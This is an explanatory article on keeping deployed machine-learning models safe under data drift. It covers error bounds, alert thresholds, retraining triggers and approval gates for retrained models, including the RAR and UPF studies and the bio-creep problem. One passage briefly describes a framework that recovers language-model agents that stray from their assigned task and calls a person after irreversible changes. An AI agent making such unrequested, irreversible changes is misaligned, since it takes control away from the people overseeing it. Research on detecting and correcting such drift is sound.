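The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas lets the model keep working until the data show that it has become harmful, so the test raises no alarm when labels are too scarce. Drift2Act lets the model work only while the data show that it is safe, and hands over to a person when there are too few labels to show this. By the cost rule, the stricter arrangement suits decisions where an undetected fault costs far more than a person's time.

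At each step t, the system takes a random sample of n cases from a recent window and finds the share r that the model got wrong. The upper bound is

U = r + √( ln(π²n² / (6δₜ)) / (2n) ), where δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²)

The square root is a safety margin that shrinks as n grows. The terms n² and t² widen it to allow for a sample size that the system chooses as it goes and for repeated checks over time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate in the window is never above U. If the system predicts only while U is at or below the limit τ, then with the same probability it never predicts while the window's true error rate is above τ.

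The controller uses the bound as follows:

1. Monitors of the inputs and the model's confidence, and of calibration where labels exist, estimate the probability of each kind of drift.
2. The system requests 8 labels in calm periods, 32 when the monitors give strong signals or U is close to the limit, and 64 when U is above it.
3. If U ≤ τ, it chooses among cheap measures: do nothing, recalibrate the probabilities, adapt the model slightly or buy more labels.
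4. If U > τ, it hands cases over and schedules a rollback, or retraining if it has rolled back too recently.

The guarantee assumes that each mistake counts as a loss between 0 and 1 and that the sample is uniformly random, which rules out labels from investigators who look only at suspicious cases. It also applies to the average over a past window. In the tests, the window held 1,024 cases and labels arrived 50 steps late. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 50%, about 340 cases from after the jump would have to enter the window before its average reached the 20% limit.

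Lamaakal and colleagues ran the system on three streams of images. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from several hospitals, whose equipment produces different-looking images. DomainNet moves between styles such as sketches, paintings and photographs. The third stream consists of small photographs with simulated drift. The table compares the controller with a version that chose its actions without the bound. A violation is a time step with an error rate above 20%. Costs are in the researchers' own units, with retraining set at 12, a rollback at 1.5, a handover at 0.3 and a label at 0.05.

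| Stream | Violations without the bound | Violations with it | Cost without the bound | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 7 | 0 | 18.7 | 24.6 |
| DomainNet | 11 | 1 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Simulated drift | 8 | 0 | 16.8 | 21.2 |

On these figures, the bound removes nearly all violations and raises cost by about 26% to 32%. A system that only raised alarms had 46 to 63 violations.

There are two reasons to doubt the figures. First, the published settings use at most 64 labels. With δ at 0.05, the safety margin alone is then at least 0.31, so the bound would be above the limit of 0.20 even if the model made no mistakes, and the system would never be allowed to predict. Getting below the limit with an error-free sample would take about 180 labels at the first step and 370 by the thousandth. Second, the results conflict with the paper's definitions. On Camelyon17, the controller took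 62 steps after a drift to bring the error rate back under the limit. Each of those steps should have counted as a violation, but the table lists none. Neither problem affects the mathematical guarantee, but the size of the benefit remains unknown.

Where to set the boundary also depends on the prices of handovers and labels. A handover costs as much as six labels, although both may require human work. A higher handover price would make frequent handovers less attractive.

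A random sample would also work poorly for the invented bank. Frauds make up 0.2% of its payments, so 370 random payments would contain fewer than one fraud on average. A model that flagged nothing would have an error rate of only 0.2%. Lamaakal and colleagues allow random sampling within predefined groups. The bank could use such groups to label more high-scoring payments, but it would then need a separate limit for each group.

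### One boundary or several levels

A system can often check a reading again instead of ignoring it or calling a person. Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, do nothing, or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A test is worthwhile above the lower threshold, but above the higher one the doctor should treat without testing.

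The same reasoning works for the hourly check. Suppose a person would avert $2,000 in losses if the fault is real and a call costs $200, so without another test the threshold for calling is 10%. A second automatic test costs $10, detects 95% of faults and gives a false alarm 2% of the time. Expected costs are lowest if the system runs this test when the probability of a fault is between about 0.8% and 65%, and calls without testing above that range. An alarm with a 4.5% chance of being real therefore justifies the test but not an immediate call. If the second test is also positive, the probability rises to 69% and the system should call. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors. If a holiday sale caused a false alarm in the first test, it may cause one in the second as well.

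Levels can also reflect how fast harm accumulates. Engineers who run large websites have worked on this for years, and Google's *Alerting on SLOs* compares several designs. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the failures the firm has agreed to tolerate.

A single alert threshold works badly. If the system alerts whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1%, engineers could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the target. Waiting until errors have continued for an hour reduces unnecessary alerts, but a total outage then uses 140% of the month's error budget before the system alerts anyone. Repeated short failures may never trigger such an alert, because each recovery resets the timer.

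Google instead recommends these starting points:

| Share of the 30-day budget used | Period | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | Page an engineer immediately |
| 5% | 6 hours | Page an engineer immediately |
| 10% | 3 days | File a ticket for the next working day |

Each level also has a shorter window, one twelfth as long, and alerts only while the problem still appears in it. This prevents old failures from keeping an alert active. The drawback is that people have to choose and maintain more numbers.

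These budgets need many events, counted promptly. In Google's example of a service with ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and would page someone immediately. A model whose labels arrive slowly has a similar problem, and its failures become known too late for an hourly level to help. Grading therefore works best on quantities available quickly, such as missing data, failed predictions or investigators' findings.

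The invented bank had one boundary for alert precision, 30% on a seven-day average, and the average fell to it on Thursday. If the bank had added a second boundary of 25% on a single day, then with 200 checks and a true precision of 20%, it would have had about a 95% chance of triggering a call to an engineer on Monday night. With precision at its normal 40%, the second boundary would almost never be reached by chance. The seven-day average could still have caught smaller, lasting declines.

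### Thresholds that update themselves

Some monitoring tools calculate their own thresholds from recent data. The "dynamic thresholds" in Microsoft's Azure Monitor learn the hourly, daily and weekly patterns of a metric, so one rule can cover hundreds of metrics without anyone choosing a number for each. This is useful for quantities that rise and fall for harmless reasons, such as the number of payments, where a fixed limit might raise an alarm every December.

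Dynamic thresholds can miss slow change. According to Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds*, the tool calculates its limits from the last ten days of data, and slow changes in behaviour "probably won't trigger an alert".

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a system warns when today's error rate is more than three percentage points above the average of the previous ten days. The error rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.1 points a day. The previous ten days are on average 5.5 days back, so today's rate is always 5.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 points above their average. After a year the error rate is 46.5%, and the system has not warned anyone. Random variation might cause occasional warnings, but if the variation stayed the same, they would be no more frequent at 46% than at 11%. With a fixed boundary at 15%, the system would have called a person after about 50 days.

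If the margin is m and the baseline is the average of the previous k days, a steady rise goes undetected when it is slower than 2m/(k + 1) a day. With a margin of three points and a ten-day baseline, that is about 0.55 points a day. A longer baseline catches slower rises, but it also takes longer to adjust to harmless changes.

Sudden faults cause a different problem. If the error rate jumps by ten points and stays there, the same system warns for seven days and then stops, because it now treats the new level as normal. Microsoft had a version of this problem in Azure Monitor, where long outages could distort the thresholds long afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022), the tool now recognises prolonged outages and leaves them out of the data it learns from. This protects the thresholds from faults the tool recognises, but not from a slow decline, which contains no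 distinct fault to recognise.

A firm can combine self-updating limits on inputs and traffic with a fixed limit on harm that only a person may change. The fixed limit matters most in a system that retrains itself, because each retraining can reset the baseline. Suppose a model starts with 90% accuracy, and the system warns if accuracy falls five points below the current model's starting level. Each month the task gets harder, and the replacement model starts one point lower than its predecessor did. The replacement may still beat the old model on recent data, so the release looks like an improvement. After eleven retrainings accuracy is 79%, but no model has fallen five points below its own starting level. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their test also works with an absolute limit, such as a warning when accuracy drops below 80%. With that limit, the system in this example would call a person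 within a year, once there were enough labels to confirm the drop.

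## Choosing between retraining, warning a person and going back

When a measurement crosses a boundary, the right response depends on the problem. Retraining helps if the world has changed and there are enough new labels to learn from. Rolling back helps if the latest model is at fault. If the input data are broken, a person has to repair them. The invented bank's system retrained and rolled back before it called an engineer, and only the call led to a repair.

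### What starts a retrain

Firms use four main kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | The system retrains when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | A set time has passed | It takes no account of whether anything has changed |
| Error threshold | The recent error rate passes a set number | Chance runs of mistakes can set it off |
| Detector | A statistical test signals a change | The change may do no harm |
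| Predicted benefit | The expected saving exceeds the cost | It needs a forecast for a model that does not exist yet |

Suppose a retrain costs the invented bank $5,000 in computing and checking, and the new model would catch ten more stolen cards a day, worth $100 each. The retrain pays for itself if that advantage lasts longer than five days. To use predicted benefit as a trigger, the bank has to estimate how large the advantage will be and how long it will last.

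*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) traces work on this estimate to Žliobaitė and colleagues, who proposed in 2015 to judge model updates by their return on investment but gave no rule for deciding when to update. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis supplied a rule in 2024 with CARA, which estimates what an ageing model costs the firm and retrains it when this cost passes a limit. CARA assumes that the data hardly change and the task stays equally difficult, but drift can break both assumptions.

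Regol and colleagues divide time into periods and define the total cost of a retraining schedule as

C = α × (number of retrains) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

Here α is the cost of one retrain, as a share of what it would cost to get every prediction in a period wrong. At α = 0.1, a retrain costs as much as ten extra percentage points of error for one period. The only unknown is how well present and future models will perform. Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), estimates this as follows:

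1. Use the records of past models to fit a simple regression. It predicts a model's error from when the model was trained, when it is in use and how far the data have shifted.
2. Forecast the errors of the current model and of a model trained now, each as a range of possible values with probabilities.
3. Add up the total cost of retraining now and the total cost of waiting.
4. Compare the 95th percentiles of the two totals, and retrain if the figure for retraining is lower.

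Comparing 95th percentiles makes the method cautious, because it picks the option whose bad outcome has the lower cost. In tests on seven datasets over a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest overall cost on six, and CARA was slightly ahead on flight delays. On electricity prices with a high retraining cost (α = 0.9), UPF almost never retrained, and its total cost of 2.69 nearly matched the 2.68 of a schedule chosen with perfect foresight. With a low retraining cost (α = 0.1), UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the perfect-foresight schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. ADWIN retrained about once at both settings, because a detector's decisions don't depend on cost.

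The researchers also derive a limit that a team can work out by hand. If a model trained one period later is never more than L better or worse than its predecessor, the best schedule over T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrains. With eight periods, α = 0.5 and L = 0.01 (one percentage point), the limit is 8 − 7.07 = 0.93, which is below one, so the team should not retrain at all.

Some of the researchers worked on risk models at the payment service Cash App, whose post *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* recommends the method to teams short of computing power or human supervision. A team needs a rough value for α and some records of how earlier models performed as they aged, which a new system won't have. The post gives no results from Cash App's own service.

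In an independent test of retraining rules on eight forecasting datasets, Kwak and colleagues found that neither CARA nor UPF consistently beat a schedule or ADWIN. On exchange rates, with the simplest of three forecasting models, UPF never retrained and had a squared error of 0.089, compared with 0.079 for a schedule that retrained seven times. This may be partly because Kwak and colleagues ranked the rules by forecast error, whereas UPF also tries to limit retraining. Their own trigger, which learns from past errors to predict when errors are about to rise, had the best average rank with all three models.

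An agent can also learn the decision by trial and error. The agent in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* chooses between waiting and making a small update. On flight delays, it spent 88% less time on updates than a fixed schedule and had a higher F1 score (0.21 against 0.17). But the model's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on late and punctual flights, was about 51%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The number of updates also depended heavily on the reward. The agent made about 8 when rewarded for a better F1 score and 169 when rewarded for better accuracy.

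### Schedules against reactive triggers

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared a schedule, an error threshold and the drift detector ADWIN as triggers for retraining in 3,933 simulated runs. Each system could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. A new model entered service after a delay, during which the old model kept predicting and no other retraining could start. The main test used artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the relation between inputs and answers changed halfway through. It changed all at once (abrupt drift), over 1,000 cases (gradual drift), or back and forth every 1,000 cases (recurring drift). Dasari also used records of loans and network intrusions.

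Whether the model kept learning between retrains mattered most. In runs where it made a small adjustment after every case, accuracy after the drift was about 77% on the artificial data under every rule, including never retraining. None of 54 paired comparisons showed a difference of practical importance, which Dasari defined as one that exceeded two percentage points and was large relative to its variation.

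When the model stayed fixed between retrains, 44 of the 54 comparisons showed such a difference. The table gives accuracy after the drift on the artificial data.

| Trigger | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

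The schedule clearly performed best under abrupt and gradual drift. The reactive triggers performed better under recurring drift, probably because they retrained soon after each switch, whereas scheduled retraining coincides with a switch only by chance. This advantage is uncertain because the four-point gap between the error threshold and the schedule was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.14).

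The reactive triggers lost mainly because they used their retrains badly. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its budget before the drift began, but ADWIN used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift, because errors rose too slowly to give it a sharp contrast to detect. Oddly, the error threshold's accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 49% to 72% when the wait for a new model grew from 11 cases to 520, because the longer wait kept it from wasting retrains early. The schedule lost less than a point of accuracy, although at 20 retrains it was due every 500 cases, so a wait of 520 blocked about half of them.

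The comparison is somewhat biased against error thresholds. The threshold was 27%, and the normal error rate was about 24%. The trigger averaged the last 200 cases, and chance alone gives that average a standard deviation of three percentage points, so roughly one window in seven would cross the threshold without any drift. A higher threshold or a longer window would have triggered fewer unnecessary retrains. The schedule was also certain to have about half its retraining budget left when the drift came at the midpoint.

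Dasari tested continuous updating, which looks like the simplest answer, only on a linear model whose labels arrived immediately, whereas fraud and loan defaults can take months to confirm. A model that changes after every case also never produces a separate candidate model for a team to test or a person to approve, and it starts learning from corrupted records at once.

Dasari also examined a set of 590,000 card payments and found that 190 of its 428 inputs had shifted between the earlier and later halves. Models trained on the earlier half did not consistently lose accuracy on the later one, so a system that retrained whenever its inputs shifted would have spent money for little or no benefit. Only 3.5% of the payments were fraudulent, and the errors fluctuated widely. ADWIN, which monitors errors rather than inputs, used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. Dasari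 left these data out of the main comparison because accuracy had not clearly fallen.

### Retrain-Alert-Rollback

The triggers so far decide only between retraining and waiting. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, by Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, proposes a system called RAR that can also warn a person or return to the earlier model. It retrains only if three conditions hold together:

1. A detector has signalled a change.
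2. Labels have arrived for at least 70% of a training window of 2,700 cases, which starts where the detector places the beginning of the change.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points from its level before the change.

The "before" level is the accuracy over a period that ends 200 cases before the estimated start of the change. Detectors react late, so the cases just before a signal may already contain drift, which would make the earlier accuracy look worse than it was.

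RAR keeps the current model and issues a warning if the detector signals but there are too few labels or accuracy has not fallen far enough to retrain. It also warns without a signal if accuracy has slipped somewhat or the inputs look doubtful. After a warning, it monitors more closely, and it retrains if the missing condition is met while the signal lasts.

A separate check looks for corrupted inputs, such as a column that is stuck at one value, has too many empty fields or has an average far from its usual level. RAR keeps these records out of the detector so that they cannot trigger retraining. At the invented bank, the average of the spending column would have dropped sharply when half the cards began to show zero, so RAR would probably have warned an engineer on Monday night instead of retraining.

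Every retrained model then goes through a canary release in two stages. First it handles 20% of the traffic until 300 of those cases have labels. If it does well enough, it handles all the traffic until 600 more cases have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The decision rests on the cases where exactly one of the two models was right. If the new model was right in a of these cases and the old one in b, RAR keeps the new model only if

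(a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1

With 60 such cases, a candidate passes with a split of 34 to 26 but not 33 to 27. A candidate no better than the old model would pass about 16% of the time. If the candidate falls short of the limit but is not clearly worse, RAR keeps the old model and does not count this as a rollback.

RAR rolls back during the canary release if the candidate does clearly worse than the old model, or worse than always guessing the most common answer. It also rolls back if corrupted inputs persist or labels stop arriving, because it can no longer evaluate the candidate. After a rollback, RAR may not retrain during a hold period, whose length depends on the cause of the rollback.

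| Cause of the rollback | Hold | Longest duration | What ends it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate performed badly | Soft | 1,500 cases | A fall in accuracy of 15 points, with enough labels and clean inputs |
| The inputs were corrupted | Hard | 5,000 cases | 200 clean cases in a row |

A hold stops the system from repeatedly building and rejecting nearly the same model. But if real drift begins soon after a fault, a long fixed hold could block an urgently needed retrain. RAR therefore allows an emergency retrain during a soft hold and ends a hard hold once the data are clean. RAR has no way to go back to an earlier model once a candidate has passed both stages.

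### How long one adaptation takes

The canary release makes RAR slow, because it has to wait for labels three times. With labels that arrive 800 cases late, one full adaptation takes:

- 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 cases to collect labels and retrain
- 800 + 300/0.2 = 2,300 cases for the first canary stage, which uses one case in five
- 800 + 600 = 1,400 cases for the second stage

The total is 6,390 cases, counted from the start of the drift and assuming the detector signals before the training labels are ready. If the world changes again within that span, RAR will still be adapting to the previous change.

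In practice, waiting for labels can take up most of the time. If frauds take 30 days to confirm, the low end of Solozobov's range, the three waits alone add up to 90 days. The invented bank would also need much larger canary stages, because 600 of its payments contain only about one fraud.

### What RAR gained and lost

The researchers tested RAR on 13 streams of data, eight of them real and five made by adding drift or faults to real ones. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions, minus penalties for its retrains, warnings and rollbacks. RAR didn't match or beat simpler policies on every stream, although they had expected it to. When a retrain lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction, either retraining on a fixed schedule or retraining at every detector signal had the best score on every stream, though on one stream without drift, retraining at every signal only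 tied with doing nothing.

RAR did better when a retrain was counted as equivalent to many wrong predictions. On four streams it beat the schedule, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing, but only when that number fell within a limited range. On one of these streams, the range was 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions. Frequent retraining was better below the range, and doing nothing was better above it. Across the four streams, the lower limit was between 41 and 237 and the upper limit between 961 and 1,984. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five, whether there was one depended on which cases were randomly sent to the canary.

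The time between changes seemed to matter, as the researchers had predicted. Three streams left RAR enough time to finish adapting, and it beat detector-triggered retraining on two of them, even when retraining needed few resources. The other four streams did not leave enough time, and RAR lost on three of them and showed no clear difference on the fourth. However, the test covered only seven streams, and one of the two wins became a loss when the researchers repeated the test with another type of model.

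A simpler rule also did well. After a detector signal, it retrained only if the loss of accuracy, multiplied by the usual number of cases between signals, exceeded the cost of retraining, measured in wrong predictions. With a loss of five percentage points and 2,700 cases between signals, it would retrain if the cost was below 135 wrong predictions. When retraining cost ten wrong predictions or fewer, this rule beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams. At a cost of 1,000, it almost stopped retraining on two streams, where its accuracy fell to 43% and 25%, and RAR won easily.

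RAR's clearest advantage was that it retrained far less before anything had gone wrong. On the five streams where the researchers knew when the drift or fault began, it made between an eighth and a third as many early retrains as the detector-triggered policy. On one stream, RAR made 60 early retrains over 30 runs, while the other policy made 510. Some of these retrains may have been useful, since the underlying real data also drifted. Retraining less also left RAR with a lower score on four of these five streams when retraining took few resources.

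Removing the canary release, and with it all rollbacks, also raised the score on 11 of 13 streams when each retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction. The score fell on one stream and stayed the same on the other. The canary had rejected many models that would have helped. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of cases, a candidate that is really one percentage point better needs a comparison of about 3,400 cases to pass 80% of the time, and the second stage has only 600. The scores give every mistake the same weight, so they are weak evidence about settings where a bad release could do serious harm.

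Rollbacks did not protect RAR against corruption too subtle for its input check. In that test, it rolled back for poor performance in 22 of 30 runs after the corruption began. It still made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than detector-triggered retraining on a stream of 539,000 cases. One reason is that RAR retrains as soon as 70% of the labels have arrived, so its models learned from fewer examples.

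Using two kinds of hold made no difference to the score on the stream the researchers designed to test them. They then built another stream with a fault, a short clean interval and then real drift. In all 30 runs, a single fixed hold was still blocking retraining when the drift arrived, while RAR's hold had just ended. Accuracy was 67% with RAR's holds and 62% with the fixed one. Separate holds can therefore help, but the researchers chose the timing to produce this effect, and they write that both designs would have blocked retraining if the drift had come 200 cases earlier.

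The experiments also cannot show whether warning a person is worthwhile, because nobody in the simulation read the warnings, investigated or repaired anything. Each warning led to closer monitoring and carried a score penalty equal to 5% of the penalty for a retrain. A policy that could only warn made exactly the same predictions as one that did nothing, and scored slightly lower because of these penalties. On streams with added or documented drift, RAR issued roughly 25 to 50 warnings per 100,000 cases. At the invented bank's 500,000 payments a day, that would be 125 to 250 warnings a day, though a bank of that size would probably use longer windows and warn less often.

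### Finding the cause before choosing

The right response depends on the cause, as the table sets out.

| Cause | Retraining | Rolling back | Warning a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers behave differently | Helps once there are enough new labels | Usually harms, unless old conditions return | Useful while labels are scarce |
| Input data are broken | Teaches the model the fault | Removes a model that has learned the fault, but leaves the data broken | Needed for the repair |
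| The latest model is faulty | May repeat the fault | Helps | Useful for finding out what went wrong |

Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, argued early on for making diagnosis a separate step. In their example, a faulty sensor makes 80% of the labels in one batch meaningless, and a system that automatically retrains on this batch replaces a working model with a worse one. They proposed four stages: monitor the model, diagnose the cause of a decline, choose possible remedies that fit the diagnosis, and test them before applying one.

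In their version, a large language model received statistics on the data before and after a change, then listed possible causes, with a confidence score for each, and possible remedies. The system tried the remedies on recent data and adopted one only if it beat doing nothing. The researchers tested it on a simulated diabetes predictor by changing how the disease depended on the inputs and corrupting some of the values. When 5% of the values in two columns were corrupted, the system removed the suspect records, retrained on the rest and reached 93% accuracy, compared with 70% for ordinary retraining and 44% for doing nothing. With eight corrupted columns, the system's accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for ordinary retraining.

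In another test on five public datasets, the researchers multiplied some input values by a constant, and the system learned to undo this. On the forest-type dataset, it reached 73% accuracy, while retraining left accuracy at 51%. The right remedy was to correct the inputs and leave the model unchanged. All these faults were artificial, and the diagnoses were better when the corruption was obvious. The system also needed reliable recent data to test its remedies, and the invented bank lacked such data in its bad week. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, but a stronger model would still need such data.

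Newer designs give the agent more evidence to consult. Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines*, note that a symptom usually appears several steps downstream of its cause, so their proposed agent can check logs, past incidents and records of which job produced which table. Such records could have led it from the bank's falling precision to the database job that failed on Sunday. Fixed rules deal with known faults, and the agent handles those that need interpretation. In one example, a model has gradually become less accurate. The agent proposes retraining it, and an engineer approves the retraining and later the release. Their design has not been tested in an experiment. Eshun and colleagues also describe a commercial product, Databricks Genie ZeroOps, that tries its repairs on a copy of the data and applies them once a user agrees.

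A system can also choose its response based on whether it can undo the damage. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) does this for language-model agents that stray from their assigned task, which is a different problem from drift in data. If the agent has strayed but changed nothing, the system returns it to the step before it went wrong. If the agent has made a change that is irreversible or unrelated to the task, the system calls a person. The same test applies to a retrained model. A bank can restore an earlier version in minutes, but that does not recover the money lost to thefts the newer version let through.

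## Approving a retrained model

In the invented bank example, neither the automatic test nor the engineer with a veto stopped a model that had learned from a broken data table.

### What an automatic gate tests

A basic gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same labelled cases, which neither model has trained on, and compares their scores. Much depends on what the gate does with the difference. Suppose a firm will accept a small loss of accuracy in return for other benefits. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish three rules:

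- Release the candidate if its measured loss is within the tolerance.
- Release it unless the data show that its loss exceeds the tolerance.
- Release it only if the data show that its loss is within the tolerance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

The second rule gets easier to pass as the measurement gets less precise, because a small test set can rarely show that a candidate is worse than the tolerance allows. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a candidate is 20 points worse than the incumbent, the tolerance is five points and the measurement has a standard error of ten. This candidate would be released 56% of the time under the second rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the third. The same researchers also simulated a candidate that was slightly beyond the tolerance for one of 32 customer groups. It was released in 99.7% of trials under the second rule, 41%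 under the first and 2.6% under the third. If a candidate fails the third rule, the firm keeps the incumbent.

The third rule needs a lot of data. Suppose the candidate is exactly as accurate as the incumbent on a yes-or-no task, the two models disagree on 10% of cases, and the firm tolerates a loss of half a percentage point of accuracy. With a 5% limit on false passes, the gate needs about 25,000 test cases to have an 80% chance of approving the candidate. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on images of digits, it kept the incumbent in every run because they had too few test cases.

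People need not label all 25,000 cases. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that when two models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the example, labelling the 2,500 disagreements would be enough. If the models disagreed on less than 0.5% of cases, the candidate could not be more than half a point worse, and nobody would have to label anything. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without labels. Audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled a random sample of all traffic. The method doesn't cover scores that depend on more than the final answer, such as a judge's rating of a conversation.

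A gate can also mislead when the same data are used to select a candidate and to evaluate it. If a system trains 30 versions and picks the one with the best validation score, part of that score is luck. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often this matters by rescoring accepted updates on data set aside from the start. Under a rule that accepted any validation gain, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates brought no real improvement, depending on the collection of datasets. The share was 38% to 64% for gains of half a point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points.

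Sunaryono's gate splits the data into three parts, chooses a candidate using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. It probably also rejects many useful updates, since 36% to 62% of the smallest gains were real.

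Even an accurate comparison of averages can miss large changes in behaviour. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained language models on narrow updates, such as medical questions or a new policy, and recorded which answers changed. For most of these updates, only 7% to 36% of the changed answers were in the area the update was meant to affect. One medical update raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points, so an ordinary gate would have passed it. But it changed 9.9% of the answers on those subjects, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong, so the better average does not help a customer who relied on an answer that became wrong.

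### What a human sign-off can add

A reviewer who approves a retrained model just by reading its test score adds no check beyond the test. Sign-off is useful when the reviewer examines something the test doesn't cover, such as whether the data are sound, why the retrained model differs from the current one, or whether the score still measures what the firm wants.

Checking a sample of records need not take long. In the bank's bad week, about half the payments showed average spending of zero. If the engineer had opened ten payment records at random, the chance of seeing no zeros would have been about one in 1,000. She might not have known what the zeros meant, but she could have held the release and asked.

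### How small losses add up

A gate that works well for one update can fail over many. Suppose each candidate may be up to half a point less accurate than the model it replaces. Ten updates in a row can then lower accuracy by five points, even though each one passed.

Chance errors add up over repeated retraining. If a gate passes 5% of bad candidates, the probability that it passes at least one of 20 bad candidates is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A system that retrains every week could produce 20 bad candidates in five months.

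Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for a gradual decline in effectiveness from one drug to the next. It can happen when trials show that each new drug is not much worse than the last one, but nobody compares the latest drug with the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines the same problem in diagnostic software. The paper followed a proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let manufacturers update such software under a plan agreed in advance.

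They judged models on sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A candidate was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most five points worse on the other. They then simulated several approval policies:

- Approve every candidate.
- Never update.
- Compare each candidate with the latest approved model.
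- Compare each candidate with the original model.
- Compare each candidate with every model approved so far, and ration the errors that the tests may make.

The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. Specificity followed the same pattern.

| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse (final model) | Candidates improve, then alternately decline and improve (final model) | Candidates learn from more and more data (average over the run) |
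|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Not reported | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Never update | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Compare with the latest | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Compare with the original | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Compare with all, ration errors | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Only the last policy did well in both simulations. In the first, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures switched roles each time. Every step was acceptable under the rule, but when candidates were compared with the latest model, both measures fell by about seven points. Comparing them with the original prevented most of this loss but worked badly in the second simulation, where the models had improved so much that a candidate could be far worse than its predecessor and still beat the original.

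In the third simulation, approving every update works best when nearly all of them are improvements, because testing delays the release of better models. The right policy therefore depends on how often updates are bad, which a firm can estimate from its past releases.

The last policy gives its tests a shared error allowance. Each test uses up part of it, and the policy gets that part back once the test is more than 15 rounds old. This keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15-round window to 0.2, which still permits about two over 150 rounds. If the window never ended, the allowance would run out and approvals would almost stop. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

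These guarantees assume a stable population. In another simulation, where the ranking of the models kept changing, the rationed policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the original model. This is a serious limit for systems that retrain because the world is changing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy for such conditions. The policy learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates, and it may decline to predict. If the population changes only gradually, its average loss stays below the loss assigned to declining plus a set margin. The policy needs a random sample of correctly labelled cases in every round, which a fraud model doesn't get.

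### Wearing out a test set

Good test data are expensive, so firms reuse them. Developers learn something about the test set from each result, and later candidates can fit its quirks.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case in which the original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer tried 50 changes against the same 100 test cases, learned only whether each one had passed, and kept changing the model in any direction that passed. With an ordinary test each time, at least one worse model was approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the test results indicated that the model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

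A system that retrains and resubmits until a candidate passes can get a harmful model approved by chance, without anyone intending to fool the test. When Zhang and colleagues ran 100 slightly harmful candidates through one uncorrected test, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error allowance among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

### Keeping a gate sound over many updates

The simplest remedy for bio-creep is to keep the original model and test it on the same cases as each candidate. The second simulation shows that this is not enough, so a firm should also keep the best model so far and compare each candidate with it. If the world changes so much that the old models become useless, almost any candidate would beat them, and both comparisons lose their value. The fixed limit on harm described earlier still works in that case.

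If a firm spreads a fixed error allowance over all its updates, later tests must be stricter. It could give the nth test a false-pass rate of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), so that the rates never add up to more than 5%. The tenth test would then get about 0.03% and the hundredth about 0.0003%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires a gate to keep the sum of its false-pass rates finite while approving improvements without end. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that a gate cannot do both when the rates shrink in this way.

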